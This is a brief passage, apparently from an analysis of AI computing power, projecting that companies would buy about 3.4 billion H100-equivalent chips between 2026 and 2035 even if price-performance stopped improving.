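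There is little evidence that price-performance will stop improving as early as 2030, but even if it did, companies would still add a lot of computing power. They bought about 13 million H100e in 2025. In the scenario with flat spending and prices, they would buy about 3.4 billion more between 2026 and 2035, 170 times the total they had bought by the end of 2025.
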